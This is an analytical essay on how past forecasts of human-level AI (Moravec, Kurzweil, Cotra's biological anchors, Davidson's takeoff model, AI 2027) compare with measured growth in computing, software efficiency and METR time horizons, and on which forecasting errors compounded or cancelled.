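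Kurzweil's forecast was wrong mostly because his curve is a double exponential, which assumes that growth will keep speeding up. On that curve, computing per dollar should be rising 2.2-fold a year by 2026. Epoch AI estimates that for AI chips it has risen about 32 per cent a year since the early 2010s and 49 per cent a year since 2023. If growth continued at 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations a second in about 2035 at 4-bit precision and 2039 at 16-bit precision, 12 to 16 years later than Kurzweil predicted.

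Kurzweil's prediction about AI looks much better. He has long expected AI to reach human level by 2029, and several forecasters now give similar or earlier dates. If he is right, it will be largely because companies were willing to pay far more for a brain's worth of computing than he expected it to cost. At $34,000 each, the 170,000 H100 chips in the earlier training run example would cost $5.8 billion.

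Moravec had ruled out spending of this kind. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when ordinary humans were so plentiful. He expected that AI would not arrive until a machine's "brain" cost about $1,000. Yet the same essay describes training robot software on a large computer at the factory and copying the result into any number of smaller machines. AI companies justify the cost today in roughly the same way, since they can train a model once and sell it to millions of people.

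### From the brain to a training run

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, while Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to train one. Cotra's 2020 report is usually called "biological anchors" because it takes several estimates from biology and gives each a weight.

One way to estimate the computation needed to train a human-level AI is to count the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 operations a second gives a total of 10^25 over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 gives 10^23, which is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or the training methods of 2020 required many more operations than a brain does to achieve the same learning.

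Other anchors allow for less efficient learning. They start with an artificial neural network that does as much computing as a brain. The computation needed to train it depends on how many examples it must learn from and how long each one lasts, which is the time the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Suppose, for illustration, that the network uses 10^16 operations for each second of activity and needs 10^14 examples. Training takes 10^30 operations if an example lasts one second, about 6 × 10^35 if it lasts a week, and about 3 × 10^37 if it lasts a year.

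The highest anchor is the computing done by the brains of all animals during evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts this at 10^41 operations, while Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review, puts it at 10^45.

Cotra then projected how fast effective compute would grow, using separate estimates for spending, chip prices and software. The median date for AI able to transform the economy was in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this version gave a median of about 2043.

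### How Cotra's inputs fared

Astral Codex Ten compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025. The table's assumed rate for physical computing is implied by the other two figures.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Estimated from data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of software | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
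| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centers on today's scale. Part of the remaining gap in physical computing comes from developers also training each model for longer, which neither forecast included. Software accounts for more than three-quarters of the total error, measured in doublings.

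Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because image recognition is a narrow task that many researchers could work on directly, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a system as capable as a person. In the report, Cotra acknowledged spending less time on software than on any other part.

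Astral Codex Ten suggests that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, which fits the finding that the newest levels of performance become cheaper fastest. Cotra's adjustment was reasonable in principle, but it went in the wrong direction.

Such an error changes the date greatly. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI in Cotra's report at about twelve factors of ten. Covering that distance takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. The full model is more complicated, but Astral Codex Ten reports that putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version brings the date forward to about 2030. It concludes that correcting the software estimate alone would have made Cotra's forecast nearly right.

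*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, casts doubt on that conclusion. It also uses Epoch AI's data, but has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. This change alone moves the date of full economic automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The revision also lowers the training needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations of effective compute, which alone moves the date to 2032. With both changes, the central date is late 2028, and the average across scenarios is 2030.

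The second change is much less certain than the first. It assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, a figure that is hard to support with data, according to the revision. It then uses Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Cotra and Davidson probably underestimated software progress. They may also have overestimated how much computing human-level AI needs, but only the first error is well established.

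### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect forecast of hardware would be little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing, but nobody could plot researchers' knowledge, and people knew almost nothing about how much computing a mind would require at each level.

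On this view, the brain's computing power has no special importance. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who understood minds well enough could build one with less computing than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do nearly everything in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Someone who understood minds poorly might need vastly more computing than a brain uses. Computers could therefore match the brain's computing power long before or long after human-level AI arrives.

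The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that a forecast should use computing, human effort and time together, but that computing deserves the most attention. Computing had grown by many factors of ten, while human work on AI had grown by only a few. More computing also helps people develop better software, because they can run more experiments and use methods that would have been impractical on slower machines.

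Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that keeping the number of researchers constant is very different from keeping the software constant, because a steady amount of research still produces new methods. Kosoy doubted that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 however powerful the computer it ran on. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every method has a range within which extra computing helps, and that new methods matter mainly because they extend that range. Kosoy replied that this did not explain why the relation between computing and performance should stay smooth from one method to the next.

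So far, AI progress has been smoother than Kosoy or Yudkowsky feared. Astral Codex Ten finds only two clear breaks in AI's trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when models started to reason at length. Neither break involved a change in method complete enough to make effective compute meaningless. However, Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. It now seems likely that deep learning will succeed quickly.

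Shulman was right that computing has been the larger input. In Epoch AI's figures, it supplies 54 per cent of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, and software supplies the rest. But by 2020 people could estimate computing fairly well, and Cotra did. The software estimate was far less certain and received the least work, so extra work on software would probably have improved the forecast more than extra work on computing.

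An anonymous blogger called nostalgebraist pointed out at the time, in a side remark, how much the result of Cotra's report depended on a software estimate with little evidence behind it. The blogger's main criticism, that the report amounted to assuming Moore's law would continue, has held up poorly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized the report for giving the pace of software progress as a single number instead of a range. Cotra's model gave a chance of under 10 per cent to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect, and a wide range would have raised that chance.

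### Which errors grow and which cancel

If computing speed doubles every year, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's speed shifts the forecast date by 3.3 years, whether the forecast covers ten years or fifty. Kurzweil gives two estimates for the brain, 10^16 and 10^19 calculations a second. They differ a thousandfold, but his curve reaches the higher one in 2031, less than nine years after the lower one, so the choice between them makes little difference to his forecast.

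An error in a forecast's growth rate compounds every year. Software that improves threefold a year is 2.3 times better after one year than software that improves 1.3-fold, and more than 4,000 times better after ten. Kurzweil's hardware forecast and Cotra's software forecast both failed this way. The brain estimates attracted much of the criticism, probably because they look so speculative.

Some of the errors cancelled. In Cotra's report, the very high and very low anchors roughly balanced. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the result, though it was unclear whether this was good design or luck. Kurzweil expected computing prices to fall faster than they did, but he also based his dates on a $1,000 machine, and companies made up for much of the difference by spending billions. But Cotra's errors in the growth rates of computing and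 software, and perhaps in the training requirement, all pushed the forecast for AI too late.

### Extending measured performance instead

A forecaster can plot AI performance over time and extend the line, without comparing AI to the brain. In METR's original paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. One can compare several forecasts with METR's latest result by starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

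| Forecast of the longest 50% horizon | Date it refers to | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | September 2026 | 8 |
| Doubling every four months | September 2026 | 22 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | end of 2026 | 24 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | end of 2026 | over 100 |
| Measured for GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about 40 |

After just over a year, the long-run trend was about five times too low. Cotra started from a similar trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised the estimate to 24 because recent progress seemed faster. The measured horizon is at the upper end of Cotra's January range. After seeing results for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed over 100 hours, which so far looks too high. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but Cotra knew the trend well and still had trouble predicting one year ahead.

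Longer horizons may also become easier to achieve. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller tasks. Cotra suggests that once agents can reliably do about 80 hours of work, teams of them might be able to keep working on projects of almost any length. The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching improvement in the individual agent. The opposite error is possible for the earlier data. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was unusually easy, which might have led us to expect slower growth afterward, but growth sped up.

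Epoch AI's capability index has been easier to predict. Ho and colleagues extended its linear trend by three years and estimated a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. On the rescaled version of the index, the trend implies a gain of 14 to 18 points in the thirteen months after GPT-5, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used to set the scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points above GPT-5.

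The index is hard to translate into work. Ho and colleagues say that an index score of 4.4 corresponds to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks. Either way, the formula has to hold for tasks hundreds of times longer than those 2025 models could do.

### The record of AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this type is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. It draws on trends in time horizons, projections of computing power and a good deal of judgment.

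In early 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that measured progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting all fifteen numerical predictions equally gives a higher mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but seven of those predictions were about computing. The forecasters preferred to give computing less weight because most of their uncertainty was about how much capability a given amount of computing would produce.

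Their forecasts then changed several times in one year. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon results. By *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group was giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. This speedup is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is clearer how large a speedup would correspond to full automation.

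The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the roughly twofold acceleration it had found at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development.

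Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3 is a weak base for extrapolation. At the bottom of that range, the same conversion gives a speed-up due to AI of only about 1.2-fold. Outsiders also cannot check how METR arrived at the estimate, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

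Naam, however, calculates that *AI 2027* implies time horizons at 80 per cent success that are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR estimated how fast a whole company's models were improving, while Naam looked at how often an agent finishes a job without help. The horizons Naam looked at are the more direct measure for the 2027 forecasts, because those forecasts require agents that hardly need human researchers.
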